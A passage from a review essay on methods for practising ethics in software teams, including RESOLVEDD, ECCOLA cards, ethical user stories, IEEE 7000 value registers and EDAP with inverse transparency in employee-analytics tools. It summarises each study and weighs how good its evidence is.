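Vakkuri and Kemell tried RESOLVEDD in a ten-week information systems course. Five groups of four or five undergraduates each had to develop a concept and prototype of a futuristic product, using a technology from a list that included augmented reality. Using RESOLVEDD was one of the design requirements. Students attended two lectures on it, received step-by-step instructions and could ask the teachers questions in regular sessions. In the final week, they presented a demo and a poster showing the ethical issues, their solutions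 and their reasons. The researchers interviewed each group after the course ended. The researchers describe the products only briefly and do not describe any of them as an analytics system.

The students disliked RESOLVEDD. One team said that "we only remembered it was there when we had already designed something", and another said the work felt artificial because there was nothing to gain from it. They did find it useful to talk to one another. The teams held their own discussions of ethical issues and used RESOLVEDD mainly to report them. One team admitted that it then had to select an angle to force the discussion into the required form.

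The reports were still useful because they recorded decisions, reasons and the options teams had discarded while the projects were under way. The AcaWriter team's account, written afterwards, could not show which reasons had counted at the time. But a team that chooses an angle for its report after the discussion may leave out whatever does not fit, so the reports probably make the deliberation look tidier than it was.

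There is much less evidence that the products changed. In the clearest case, a team worried about misuse decided that its product, a vehicle, would register its owner biometrically so that nobody else could use it. This was a decision about a concept, and the paper reports no test of the feature. Biometric registration could also create a privacy problem, because the vehicle would need its owner's biometric data. Another team discussed people losing their jobs to AI, but the paper reports no effect on its design. Vakkuri and Kemell conclude that RESOLVEDD made the design process more transparent, but not the product.

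They also conclude that the mere presence of an ethical tool made the students more responsible, even though the course had imposed it. This conclusion rests on the students' accounts of their discussions. Nobody measured their sense of responsibility beforehand, and no group worked without RESOLVEDD. When the interviewers asked who would be accountable for the products, some students replied that these were only concepts and prototypes, much as the developers at CENS had when they put off privacy features. Others said the end user would be accountable.

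Vakkuri and Kemell accept that another method might have worked equally well. A scheduled discussion with somebody taking notes might have been enough, judging by what the students said.

### ECCOLA: questions for each sprint

The researchers decided that software teams needed a method made for them and developed ECCOLA, a set of 21 cards. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2021) describe its seventh version in *ECCOLA*. Six cards cover transparency, three cover accountability, three cover safety and security, and there are two each on fairness, data, agency and oversight, and wellbeing. The remaining card is for analysis at the start. The researchers based the content mainly on the IEEE document and the European Union's guidelines for trustworthy AI.

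Each card explains why an issue matters, suggests what to do about it and gives a practical example. Half of the card is blank for developers to write on. Card 7, on privacy and data, has questions about what data the system uses, whether any are personal and, if so, why. Other questions cover whether the team informs people about this, what it has done to protect their privacy, and who decides how the data are collected and used.

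At the start of a sprint, the team picks the cards relevant to the work ahead and briefly notes why it chose some and left out others. During the sprint, the developers keep the chosen cards at hand and write down what they discussed and did. At the end, they check that they took the planned actions and revise the selection for the next sprint. The annotated cards form a running record of choices and trade-offs.

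In *ECCOLA*, an earlier paper on the method, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2020) explain that the method's purpose depends on who is using it. It should lead a product owner, who is responsible for the backlog, to write requirements that involve ethics, and a team of developers to discuss the issues and make decisions.

A team adding the office filter to the invented dashboard would presumably pick card 7. If asked what it had done to protect privacy, the team could truthfully answer that the dashboard shows averages only for groups of five or more. The question might lead someone to wonder whether that minimum still protected privacy with the filter, but the team could also write down its answer and move on.

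### Seven versions of the deck

The researchers tried each version on somebody, collected notes and comments, and rewrote the deck.

| Version | Who tried it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 student teams with ideas for autonomous shipping | Practical examples added, academic language reduced |
| 2 | The same teams, a week later | Numbered cards and a sheet of instructions |
| 3 | The same teams, near the end of the course | Free choice of cards instead of one fixed process |
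| 4 | Two members of a blockchain project, with an adapted deck | Space for notes, more on stakeholders |
| 5 | Eight researchers in a conference workshop | Colour-coded themes, better examples |
| 6 | Further workshops and the first companies | Clearer wording and layout |
| 7 | Three companies | Trial still under way in 2021 |

None of the real projects in the table is identifiable as an analytics system. One of the companies sold data-driven solutions, but the paper does not describe the product it was working on. In the workshops, participants designed hypothetical systems that were closer to analytics. One would filter and evaluate immigration applications, and another would monitor the spread of COVID-19. Both would turn records about people into information that officials act on.

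The researchers examined the students' cards and found that 53 per cent of teams had used the cards on principles of AI ethics, compared with an average of 75 per cent for the other cards. Students wrote most about practical subjects such as data handling and least about subjects such as accountability. The students also found the fixed process too heavy, so later versions let teams choose.

Users prefer to choose which cards they use, but this makes difficult subjects easy to skip. Vakkuri and colleagues raise this problem and say they do not know whether users make informed decisions about which cards to exclude. A team that finds fairness hard to discuss could leave out both fairness cards in every sprint and still follow the method, as long as it noted a reason.

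The researchers observed discussions and collected annotated cards, which is good evidence that ECCOLA gets people to talk and write. The evidence from companies is weaker. Eleven people at the three firms were using the deck, and in informal conversations they reported no trouble fitting it into agile development. The researchers had not yet collected annotated cards from the firms or formally interviewed anyone there.

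They report no evidence that any software improved, and they do not claim that ECCOLA produces ethical systems. They are less consistent about its effect on deliberation. They first write that they cannot claim an increase over using no tool, because they had no control groups, but shortly afterwards they write that one can already argue for such an increase. The first statement is right. Most of the revisions made the deck easier to understand and use, which is a reasonable aim, but a deck can become easier to use without affecting the product.

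*How to Write Ethical User Stories*, which appeared in 2021, came from a trial that did have a control group.

### From a card to the backlog

In agile development, a user story is a short description of something a user wants from the software, usually in the form "As a..., I want to..., so that...". It goes into the backlog with acceptance criteria, the conditions the finished feature must meet. In *Making ethics practical*, Halme, Jantunen and colleagues (2024) propose ethical user stories, which have an extra field that refers to the ethical principle or card behind the story. Developers sometimes forget why they included a requirement, and this reference helps them trace a feature back to its reason.

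Their example comes from a project to develop a "smart" harbour terminal in which a machine-learning system would estimate and manage passenger flow. The customer wanted the system to be ethical, and the project used ECCOLA. One question became a backlog item as follows:

- **Card 7:** does the system use or collect personal data, and if so, why?
- **Story:** a passenger wants to be sure that the system does not store her data unnecessarily, so that nobody can misuse or steal them.
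- **Acceptance criteria:** storage and collection comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law; the operator communicates its privacy policy and follows it; and the system anonymises or destroys identifying data within the legal time frame.

This story is very close to a value hierarchy, with privacy as the value, avoiding unnecessary storage as the norm, and the acceptance criteria as the requirements. Unlike Shilton's table of requirements at CENS, it is also where developers look for their tasks.

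The weak point is the phrase "within the legal time frame", because the GDPR sets no general number of days. It requires organisations to keep identifiable data no longer than they need it for their purpose, so somebody still has to decide how long the harbour needs to know who walked through the terminal. Until they do, a developer can't program or test the deletion. A testable requirement would give a specific limit, such as "Delete identifying data after 24 hours".

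The harbour project produced 254 ethical user stories in two stages. First, 51 people from industry and research took part in three online workshops on passenger flow, truck traffic and the time ships spend in port. They discussed cards chosen by the people responsible for each area and wrote 367 notes. Then eight Jyväskylä researchers working as developers in the project turned the notes into stories over a series of online meetings. About half of the stories concerned passenger flow. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021), written during the project, describes the process as rather ad hoc.

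Researchers therefore did the part that software teams tend to find hardest. In their paper on ECCOLA, Vakkuri and colleagues had argued that a company cannot outsource ethics or implement it by hiring an expert. The harbour project shows that developers who know the cards well can turn a workshop's notes into backlog items, but not that an ordinary team would set aside the time to do this.

### Did anyone build the stories?

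Two student trials came before the harbour project. In the first, 15 teams of master's students spent six weeks on a real case from a client company. Nine teams used some of the ECCOLA cards and six worked without them. Together the teams wrote 298 user stories. In the second, 27 of the students individually wrote 137 stories for a hypothetical system, again with and without the cards. Several evaluators judged whether each of these stories dealt with a subject covered by ECCOLA, and counted 54 as ethical.

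Halme and colleagues do not say how many of the 54 came from students who had the cards, a comparison that would have shown whether ECCOLA made a difference. After the first trial, they remark that students seemed able to write ethical stories even without an ethical prompt. If so, some of the cards' apparent effect may come simply from asking people to write stories about users.

The stories seem to take little time. Students reported spending an average of 18 minutes on each of the 102 stories for which they gave times, with no apparent difference between ethical stories and others.

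The first student trial provides the best evidence that any of these methods affected software. The course included weekly checks on whether teams had implemented their stories, and the teaching staff later assessed this against the acceptance criteria. Halme and colleagues report that the stories they regarded as ethical were implemented, but they do not say how many there were, describe the features or compare the completion rate with that of ordinary stories. The students also knew that their teachers would check, whereas a commercial team behind schedule may not face such checks. The researchers do not explain what the client's system did, so it is unclear whether it was an analytics system.

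Halme and colleagues had no data on whether the harbour user stories were implemented. They relied on the common and plausible view that developers are more likely to build well-written stories. However, the PEIR team never implemented its plan to delete raw location data after six months, even though the plan was short, precise and testable.

The number of stories is also inconclusive, because *Making ethics practical* counts a story as ethical if it refers to an ethical framework such as ECCOLA. The 254 harbour stories are good evidence that the participants used the cards. A researcher could now compare the stories with the finished terminal, which the paper names as the next step.

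### Commitment or form-filling

Vakkuri and Kemell distinguish between using a method because somebody demands it and using it because one wants to. They conclude that imposed commitment brings immediate results but ends when the pressure ends. Their interviews support the claim about immediate results better than the claim that commitment ends. None of the teams wanted to keep using RESOLVEDD, but the researchers did not follow the students into later projects, where some might have started discussing misuse without having to fill in a form.

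*A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (2021) cites an early validation in which the cards drew developers' attention to ethics even when nobody enforced their use. This is encouraging, but drawing attention to ethics is a modest result, and some of the companies that later tried ECCOLA had volunteered.

Vakkuri and Kemell defend imposing a method by pointing out that many organisations adopted agile development because managers insisted on it, whatever the developers thought. The comparison is useful, but ethical tools are easier to ignore. Agile development changed how a team planned all its work, so nobody could ignore it for long. A team can easily ignore ECCOLA's cards, and it could complete RESOLVEDD after designing the product. This is a good argument for putting ethical requirements in the backlog, where the team at least has to decide to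 postpone them.

The source of the pressure also matters. A course ends after ten weeks, but a customer or regulator may still be involved when the product launches. Vakkuri and colleagues conclude from their interviews that regulation makes developers consider ethical issues and raises their awareness. However, the healthcare developer, their main example, said that clear rules meant the team thought about ethics less. A team that follows good rules without reflecting on them may protect patients just as well, but it still needs to reflect on cases the rules do not cover, such as a new filter that bypasses a minimum group size.

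Language models are also making form-filling easier. *Leveraging LLMs for User Stories in AI Systems* (2025) used them to write user stories for AI systems and found that many of the stories on ethics lacked depth, though current models probably write better ones than the older models it used. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI-Based Systems* (2025) goes further and uses language models to raise ethical requirements, which could help a team that has nobody else to do it. But when software can fill a backlog with well-phrased concerns in minutes, the stories no longer prove that anyone on the team has thought about those concerns.

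Other researchers are using language models to make people think harder when they fill in an assessment form. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes a responsible AI (RAI) tool modelled on Microsoft's assessment guide, which practitioners usually complete as a static template. When users reach the fairness questions, they can ask for stories that a language model generates from their description of the system.

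Recent trials still mostly measure what people think of a method. In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (2026), thirty participants rated a new set of cards on values and harms 5.87 out of 7 for usefulness on average. One said that ethics no longer seemed to be "a checkbox at the end" and instead constrained the design from the start. ECCOLA's designers hoped for this too, but a high rating cannot show whether ethics continues to constrain the design until launch. Murashova, Lindblom and colleagues (2025) combined a security risk analysis method with structured storytelling and concluded that ethical risk assessment of AI is feasible in practice, but this conclusion concerns only the process.

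Companies also have to decide who is responsible for ethics work. *Implementing AI ethics in practice and the question of 'who?'* (2025) interviewed managers and developers at three companies and found that each divided the work differently. In *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025), four industry experts said that their personal values guided their decisions on issues such as data privacy. They also stressed that organisations have to support people who raise concerns. Even a committed developer may need the agreement of someone with authority over the backlog.

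*HADA* (2025) assumes that authority in its demonstration of a loan decision system, which is closer to analytics than most of the student projects. A customer complains that the bank used questionable data, an auditor examines the decision, and a "value and ethics manager" has the software changed to exclude that data from future decisions. However, the researchers wrote the complaint and all the roles themselves, and they included no one who was waiting for a different feature.

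## The IEEE 7000 standard: a register that ties values to requirements

The IEEE 7000 standard gives authority over ethics to the organisation's top leaders, who rank the values a product should serve and sign the ranking. The team then derives technical requirements from each value and numbers every step in a document called the value register. Someone outside the team should be able to pick a feature and use the numbers to trace it back to the value behind it.

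The standard took five years to write. Sarah Spiekermann, who had earlier fitted parts of value sensitive design into the waterfall model, helped start the project in 2016, wrote the first drafts and was vice-chair of the working group. In *What to Expect From IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann (2021) reports that the group answered more than a thousand comments before IEEE approved the seventh draft on 16 June 2021. ISO, the international standards body, adopted the text in November 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. In April 2026, ISO's catalogue still listed this edition as published (stage 60.60) and showed no revision (ISO, 2022). ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so the first review is due by about 2027.

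Spiekermann and her colleagues at the Vienna University of Economics and Business (WU Vienna) have built an approach called value-based engineering around the standard.

### From a first sketch to a ranking

The process begins with a concept of operation, which roughly describes the system, the people it affects, the data it handles and where those data go. It includes outside services, because a leak at a cloud provider harms people as much as a leak at the company. The team estimates how much control it has over each service.

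Next, the team and a broad group of stakeholders work out which values are at stake. Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, give them three questions, each taken from a school of moral philosophy:

1. What good and bad consequences could the system have for direct and indirect stakeholders? (utilitarianism)
2. What could widespread use do to people's character? (virtue ethics)
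3. Which of these values matter so much to you that you would want a universal law to protect them? (duty ethics)

A fourth question comes from the philosophical or spiritual tradition of the region where people will use the system. The questions are partly a response to Manders-Huits's call for an explicit ethical theory. But they supply several theories, so a team still has to decide what to do when the answers conflict.

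Teams are supposed to do this without starting from a published list of principles. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes students who analysed a system for tracking customers' locations inside a fashion shop. One group had read a list that included privacy, and named privacy the most important ethical challenge. Another group had not read the list but had visited the shop and talked to elderly customers. They decided that helpfulness was the most important value, because customers cared less about privacy if sharing their location got them help on the spot. Spiekermann and Winkler present this as evidence that lists influence what people notice. The visit could explain the difference just as well, since apparently only one group had met customers.

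A specialist called a value lead sorts the stakeholders' answers into clusters. Each cluster has a core value, such as privacy, and several value qualities, which are the ways the system could support or undermine that value. For privacy, these could include informed consent and data security. The value lead also adds qualities from law and philosophy that the stakeholders did not mention.

Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the clusters by seven criteria. They consider whether the system is good for society, whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking, and whether the system protects the environment. They also check the ranking against the business mission, the organisation's own principles and existing ethical guidelines. Laws and human rights agreements set limits on the ranking. The fashion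 shop, for example, could not rank privacy so low that it broke data protection law.

Spiekermann and Winkler do not want teams to treat core values as trade-offs. They follow the philosopher Max Scheler, who argued in the early twentieth century that values have a natural order, in which those that endure and are worth having for their own sake rank above merely useful ones. Respect between doctors therefore outranks efficiency. This gives a team more guidance than value sensitive design does, but the team still has to decide how much of the lower value to give up. For example, a company that puts privacy above convenience still has to decide whether its dashboard can have an office filter.

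### What an entry contains

For each value quality, the team writes one or more ethical value requirements, which can be technical or organisational. In the fashion shop, one organisational requirement would be to employ enough staff to respond when customers press the app's help button. A requirement for informed consent might be that the information is "instantly accessible and comprehensible for laypeople". Teams should add measurable thresholds where they can, because otherwise a company could decide that several pages of legal text are comprehensible enough.

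The last step is risk-based design. For each requirement that management cannot meet alone, the team lists threats, or ways the requirement could fail, and chooses controls, which are system requirements that counter those threats. If a failure could seriously harm people, or the law requires special care, the team also assesses the possible damage, chooses controls to match and documents the remaining risk.

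Van de Poel's value hierarchy has no separate level for threats, and the developers of the invented team dashboard needed one. Their register might have contained this entry:

| Number | Level | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Core value | Privacy |
| 2.1 | Value quality | Secrecy of one employee's activity towards managers |
| 2.1.1 | Ethical value requirement | Managers cannot work out any individual's weekly commits |
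| 2.1.1-T1 | Threat | A manager filters out one person and subtracts the totals |
| 2.1.1-C1 | Control | Fixed, non-overlapping groups of at least five, with no filter |

An auditor who wonders why the dashboard has no office filter can find control 2.1.1-C1 and trace it up to the threat, the requirement and the value, privacy. A developer who wants to add a filter two years later can do the same. The register is especially useful for features the team left out, because there is no code where the team could explain the decision.

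The register depends on the team thinking of the right threats. This entry, for example, does not cover a group that averages zero commits.

The register should also name the stakeholders who took part and record their disagreements. Executives sign the priorities, and engineers endorse the level of risk they accept. Spiekermann and Winkler expect people to act more responsibly when their names are on a decision, and they treat a refusal to sign as a reason to reconsider the decision. Signing could also make people more cautious about what they write down, but a team that kept the register properly would still leave a fuller record than any of the earlier projects. The register would include reasons recorded during the work, unlike the AcaWriter team's later account, and possible failures, which the harbour project's user stories did not require.

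### A start-up that wanted to rank doctors

Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019) describe the most detailed published application of the standard in *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*. They applied a draft of it to the plans of a start-up they call TM, which was preparing to launch in Austria. Patients would talk to a TM doctor by video, and the doctor would refer them to a specialist. TM's selling point was a database of highly recommended specialists, built by asking ordinary doctors which colleagues they would go to themselves.

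This database, which holds data about doctors, is the part of TM closest to an analytics system. TM also planned to train a diagnosis tool on patients' data and saw those data as a possible source of income.

The concept of operation revealed a privacy problem early. TM expected to have considerable control over patients' stored records but little over the video consultations, because the available video providers offered only standard contracts.

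TM's business material listed 12 values, including efficiency, convenience and privacy. Eighteen pairs of master's students then imagined how the service would affect patients, doctors and others. The researchers extracted 93 different values from the students' answers and grouped them into 14 clusters, including trust, equality, privacy, honesty and fairness.

Later papers give other totals for the case. In 2020, Spiekermann and Winkler reported 214 negative and 253 positive "value potentials", which probably include repeated ideas. Their 2022 article gives 54 values that the platform could violate and 63 that it could promote. The 2022 figures would fit the original total of 93 if 24 values were on both lists (54 + 63 − 93 = 24). Such overlap is possible because TM could protect the privacy of patients too shy to visit a surgery but also put their health data at risk.

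The increase from 12 values to 93 is less impressive than it sounds, because companies write business plans to attract investors, and 36 students told to look for harms and benefits were bound to find more. The 2020 paper attributes the results to "stakeholder representatives", but the 2019 report makes clear that the students were simulating the real stakeholders.

The researchers recommended making knowledge the core value and turning the platform into a place where doctors could advise one another. TM's chief executive chose equality instead, because he wanted everyone to have access to a good specialist. He ranked empathy, fairness and efficiency lowest. The researchers then moved privacy above trust because of the strict laws on health data. The ranking came from the chief executive's mission and the law, and Scheler's natural order seems to have had little influence on it.

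The fairness cluster included the risk that good doctors would be left out because their colleagues recommended friends. Part of this concern remained in the trust cluster, which also covered the exclusion of specialists. But the researchers then removed every value quality that TM could not influence through its own measures. This makes the requirements more practical, although a harm that a company cannot control may be a good reason not to build the product. Spiekermann and Winkler do require teams to consider not building it.

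The policy statement drafted for the chief executive's signature promised to care for "the privacy of the patients it interacts with" but did not mention the privacy of the doctors whom colleagues were assessing. The final recommendations improved on this by calling for a risk assessment that also covered data on specialists and on the doctors who recommended them. The report ends before the design phase, so it includes no finished feature that an outsider could trace back to a value.

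According to Spiekermann and Winkler, the analysis identified a risk that ranking doctors would make them envious, competitive and dishonest. The chief executive heard this a year into the project and did not want to accept it. He spent another year talking to doctors' associations, which refused to cooperate, and eventually gave up the ranking.

The warning is already in the 2019 report, so it was probably not hindsight. It is good evidence that the method can identify a serious problem in advance. But the chief executive cancelled the ranking only after the associations refused, so the case does not show that the method changed the product.

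### Planning ethics before there is code

Spiekermann and Winkler concluded from this experience that teams should start early, while the purpose of the business can still change. This suits agile teams badly, because they expect requirements to change during a project, and ethical issues can change too. A team may not think of an office filter until the sixth sprint, after the executives have signed the priorities and the team has listed its threats. A long analysis at the start also delays the first working version, which the team could have learned from.

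*Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* accepts part of this objection. One abstract lists compatibility with agile development as a challenge, and the full paper says the method "requires some backpedaling" from agile practice. It argues that the extra time and documentation are worth it, citing Volkswagen, where it took months to establish who had decided to build the software that misrepresented the cars' emissions.

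They also argue that teams can handle low-risk requirements within their existing agile process. After launch, the team should keep monitoring the system and add any newly discovered values to the ranking or the requirements. IEEE's *Standard model process addressing ethical concerns during system design* describes the standard as relevant to organisations "using their own life cycle models", which also allows for agile development.

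This works reasonably well for problems that appear after launch, but less well for features proposed between sprints. The team could reopen the register whenever a backlog item would give someone a new view of personal data. Under that rule, the team would have drawn up a new list of threats for the office filter. Some teams instead make ethical deliberation part of every sprint. This agile approach would also have been of limited use to TM, because its health data required the full risk assessment.

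### Other users and the City of Vienna

Most reports of success come from people connected with the method. Spiekermann interviewed the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, who estimated an "80–85% change in terms of how you design a system" and said he would use the method again. That suggests a large effect, but it is one person's estimate. appliedAI's *Value based engineering*, a summary of a talk, describes what appears to be the same project, an AI system for finding talented young people in Africa. The talk went as far as ethical value requirements and did not cover the design phase.

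WU Vienna's *Digital Humanism Starts with Good IT Design* reports that BMW and UNICEF "successfully tested" the standard, but does not explain what counted as success. It adds that the UNICEF project won a Living Standards Award in 2023. IEEE, which publishes the standard, gave the award to Spiekermann's own institute, according to IEEE's *Living Standards Award*.

Spiekermann also co-founded the VBE Academy, which offers training in the method. The research papers and dissertations it lists are all by her group. In one of them, *Bridging ethics and technology design* (2023), Kathrin Bednar had students write a technology roadmap and then examine a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine platform from the three ethical perspectives. The perspectives strongly influenced which values the students identified. This result supports the first part of the process, but it cannot show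 whether a team would build better software.

Spiekermann and Winkler also claim that the method detects ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development. This claim appears to rest on the same line of research. But a roadmap is mainly a plan for features, so students would naturally name more harms when asked about them directly.

Till Winkler, who helped develop the method, acknowledges in his dissertation abstract, in WU Vienna's *Projekte pro Jahr*, that nobody has developed the same software in parallel to compare such frameworks properly, and that case studies have limits.

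The City of Vienna could provide more useful evidence because it runs a real public service. In October 2024, it announced that it would use value-based engineering to improve Mein Wien, its online portal for residents, and aim for at least one certification against the standard. Each year, it plans to add personalised services for events such as the birth of a child or a move to a new home. These services could save residents a lot of paperwork, but they could also let officials combine records that people gave to different departments for different purposes.

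A Meetup event listing is more cautious, saying that the city is evaluating the method's principles for its projects. The City of Vienna's *Digitale Agenda Wien 2030* (2025), a ten-page progress report, appeared in March 2025, only five months after the announcement. Nobody appears to have published a value register for Mein Wien or an account of a feature that the city changed or cancelled because of the method.

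## Tools for analysing employees: teams that kept ethics reports

The IEEE 7000 process puts most ethical analysis before programming starts. A group of computer scientists and philosophers in Munich wanted developers to do it in every sprint instead, and called their scheme "ethical deliberation for agile processes" (EDAP). One of them, the software engineering professor Alexander Pretschner, later had students use EDAP while building tools for analysing programmers' work. The students updated an ethics report every two weeks, so their reasons can be compared with their software.

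### What a code of conduct leaves open

Under professional codes of conduct, software engineers should respect values such as privacy and transparency. In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) accept these values but argue that the codes are too general to settle a particular case.

Most codes of ethics include both privacy and transparency. A team may be able to improve both at first, but eventually it reaches the efficiency frontier, where more of one means less of the other. A code does not specify which point on that frontier to choose. Professional athletes might reasonably give up a lot of privacy to an anti-doping programme that tracks their location. Hardly anyone would accept the same tracking from an app that finds the shortest route to a holiday resort, although the same two values are at stake.

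According to Gogoll and colleagues, this gap encourages bad habits. Developers can pick whichever value justifies the cheapest option, or grow indifferent to an ethics code that seems to permit everything. They can also ignore the code until the software is finished, or trust their gut. Gogoll and colleagues argue for these conclusions but did not observe developers at work. They also fault codes for failing at something that not all of them attempt. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, writes that its code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Still, if a code leaves developers to weigh values themselves, they need time to do it and some idea of how.

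The group also limits what developers should weigh. In its example of a care robot, society decides whether robots should look after old people, a company decides whether to make one, a project team decides what it can do, and the developers decide how it does those things. The developers cannot remove the robot's vision, but they can blur its pictures of a person undressing or design it never to store them. A developer who thinks that managers have overlooked a serious problem has a duty to tell them.

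This is realistic about who has power in a company. In people analytics, however, it leaves developers out of the biggest decision, whether managers should have a ranking of programmers, because somebody else has usually made it before the request reaches the backlog.

### Ethics in the sprint meetings

EDAP involves three modes of thought. In the disclosing mode, developers find out which values and facts matter. In the weighing mode, they decide what to do when those values conflict. In the applying mode, they turn the decision into something technical. The researchers expect teams to move back and forth between the three.

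Their example is a talking doll that uses ChatGPT. Disclosing happens when a developer realises that anyone watching the doll's network traffic could tell when a child is playing with it, and therefore when somebody is at home. Another developer suggests sending dummy data at random times to hide the pattern, which is applying. The team has to do some weighing when it considers what an honest doll should say to a child who asks whether Santa Claus is real.

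The scheme fits these discussions into Scrum, the most common form of agile development:

| Stage | Usual purpose | What EDAP adds |
|---|---|---|
| "Sprint 0", before development | Preparation | Collect values from the company, professional codes and stakeholders, and put the central ones in the backlog |
| Sprint planning | Choose items from the backlog | Briefly discuss whether each item conflicts with those values, and decide |
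| Daily meeting of 15 minutes | Report progress | Normally nothing |
| Sprint review | Show the work to the product owner and stakeholders | Check sensitive features against the values |
| Retrospective | Improve how the team works | Revise the values if necessary |

A planning meeting lasts about four hours for a two-week sprint and up to eight for a four-week one, and each item gets a share of that time. If the team cannot agree about an item in its allotted time, it leaves the feature out of the sprint, returns the item to the product owner with a note of the disagreement, and may ask an ethicist for help. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2021), in *Empowered and Embedded*, defend the time limit with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough because the search for the best one could go on for ever.

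EDAP's time limit has a useful side effect, because a team that cannot settle an ethical question in time postpones the feature. At CENS, the phone-sensing laboratory, developers instead postponed the deletion plan and released the software. But the EDAP rule applies to every backlog item, so it can also delay a protection. If the team behind the invented dashboard could not agree on a minimum group size, that item would go back to the product owner while the averages for tiny groups went ahead. A team could avoid this by tying each protection to the feature that needs it, so that they are released or postponed together.

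Zuber and colleagues chose agile development partly because it was already common. In one industry survey, 95 per cent of respondents said their organisations practised it. They also argue that agile developers have more freedom to decide, already talk to one another about their work, and can look at a working prototype when they discuss a problem. They concede that agile methods are harder to use for products such as medical devices and aircraft. They base their case on general research into teams and motivation, and report no trial of EDAP.

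### Eight steps on a form

The written part of EDAP is a form with eight steps. Zuber, Kacianka and colleagues (2020), in *Ethische Deliberation für agile Softwareprozesse*, demonstrate it on a call centre that already records conversations for staff training. The company now wants sentiment analysis, software that estimates the speakers' emotions, so that trainers can pick out aggressive calls. The developers fill in the following:

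1. **System:** the situation, the people affected and the technical options.
2. **Values:** what the law, professional codes and each group of stakeholders consider important.
3. **Bias:** unfairness from the organisation's past, from technical limits and from later use.
4. **Conflicts:** which values clash, what the team could do, and why it prefers one option.
5. **Ethical theory:** arguments for and against from duties, consequences and virtues, needed only if step 4 has not settled the matter.
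6. **Judgement:** whether to go ahead.
7. **Implementation:** how the software will reflect the judgement, and which parts of it the software cannot reflect.
8. **Verification:** how to test whether it does.

The company in the sample entry for step 3 has a history of using all the staff data it legally can to measure performance, and once used some illegally. According to the entry, sentiment software is at most 77.1 per cent accurate, compared with 85.7 per cent for people.

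It does not work out what this means for the staff. Suppose 50 calls in 1,000 are aggressive and the software correctly classifies 77.1 per cent of each kind of call. It would flag about 39 of the 50 aggressive calls (0.771 × 50) and about 218 of the 950 others (0.229 × 950). Roughly 85 per cent of the calls on the trainer's list would be harmless, and an employee whose name kept appearing there might have done nothing wrong. A team needs this kind of calculation before it can weigh anything in step 4.

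For step 4, the form offers two sample answers. In one, the developers put the good of their client above a possible but unlikely misuse. In the other, they do not want their name on a product that someone could use to violate human dignity. The answers conflict, but either would be acceptable. EDAP therefore has much the same gap as the codes, since it requires a reason without saying which reasons are good enough. But it adds a record that an outsider can read and dispute, which Zuber and colleagues give as one of its purposes.

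The gap in step 6 is stranger, because the form gives the team no way to simply drop the feature. The team moves on to implementation after a positive judgement and returns to step 2 after a negative one. In step 7 the developers consider again whether they want to build the feature, and the accompanying text leaves that decision to them. However, a team under pressure could keep repeating the steps until it reached a positive judgement.

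### Letting employees watch the watchers

The students who used EDAP were also trying out inverse transparency, the principle that software should log every use of an employee's data and show the log to that employee. The idea comes from David Brin's 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, in which people under surveillance can watch those who watch them.

Zieglmeier and Pretschner (2023), in *Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design*, see inverse transparency as an answer to a weakness of data protection law. European law mostly tries to prevent misuse in advance, through consent and rules about what data may be used for. But employees can rarely refuse their employer, and nobody can foresee every use of data in software that changes every few weeks. They would allow more uses, record them all and deal with misuse afterwards, except for very sensitive data such as health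 records. They also say that a log alone cannot protect employees from an employer, so employees may also need a strong works council (the elected body that represents them in German companies) or another means of redress.

The design has three parts. A monitor inside the analytics tool records each use, a "safekeeper" stores the records securely, and a display shows them to the employee. If a manager looks at a programmer's commits, the programmer can see in the display who looked, what they looked at, and when.

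Ordinary dashboards do not work well with such a log. When a manager opens the home page of Jira, a program for tracking tasks, several charts load automatically. The log would record a use for every chart, even if the manager had only come to check a deadline. Employees might worry about analyses that nobody had read, and a manager who had studied them closely could say that the page had loaded them automatically. Zieglmeier and Pretschner therefore suggest blurring each chart until the manager clicks a button to show it. The tool logs the click, which shows that the manager meant to view the chart. Blurring may also reduce monitoring, since some managers will not bother to click on a chart they would otherwise have glanced at.

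### Three tools that enforced the log

Twelve master's students in computer science spent three months on the project, in four teams whose members had never worked together. Three teams built analytics tools, choosing from tasks that the researchers had developed with an industry partner. The fourth built the safekeeper and the display. The students spent two months on development and the last month using the tools to analyse their own data. The researchers taught them EDAP. At the end, each team handed in its code, its final EDAP report and a longer written analysis.

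One team wrote a program that analyses data from Git, the system in which programmers save their changes to code as commits. Among other things, it counts how many commits each developer makes at each hour of the day, which could show a manager which developers work at night. The program logs each analysis the manager selects before it produces the report, but it does not log when the manager reopens the finished report. Zieglmeier and Pretschner consider this gap in the log inconsequential, but an employee may well care how often the manager looks at the report.

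Another team added four panels to Jira. One ranks colleagues by how many code reviews they have done, work that a commit count misses. All four panels get their data through one shared component, which also writes the log. If the component can't write a log entry, the manager sees an error message instead of results.

The third team analysed the workplace messenger Slack. Its program can draw a network of who mentions whom in messages. A programmer who adds a new analysis puts one line of code above it, which logs every use before the analysis runs. If an analysis is started without logging, the whole program closes.

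In the Jira and Slack tools, a developer who forgets the safeguard breaks the product and notices at once, whereas the missing deletion feature at CENS broke nothing. Other teams could copy this design, for instance by writing programs that cannot collect data until somebody sets a deletion date.

The designs protect against forgetful developers better than against determined managers. Git gives every programmer a full copy of the project's history, so a team leader could count a colleague's commits with one command and leave no trace in the log. Zieglmeier and Pretschner acknowledge that the data must be accessible only through monitored tools, which they expect cloud software to make easier. They also acknowledge that nobody can stop a manager from photographing the screen.

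### The reports beside the features

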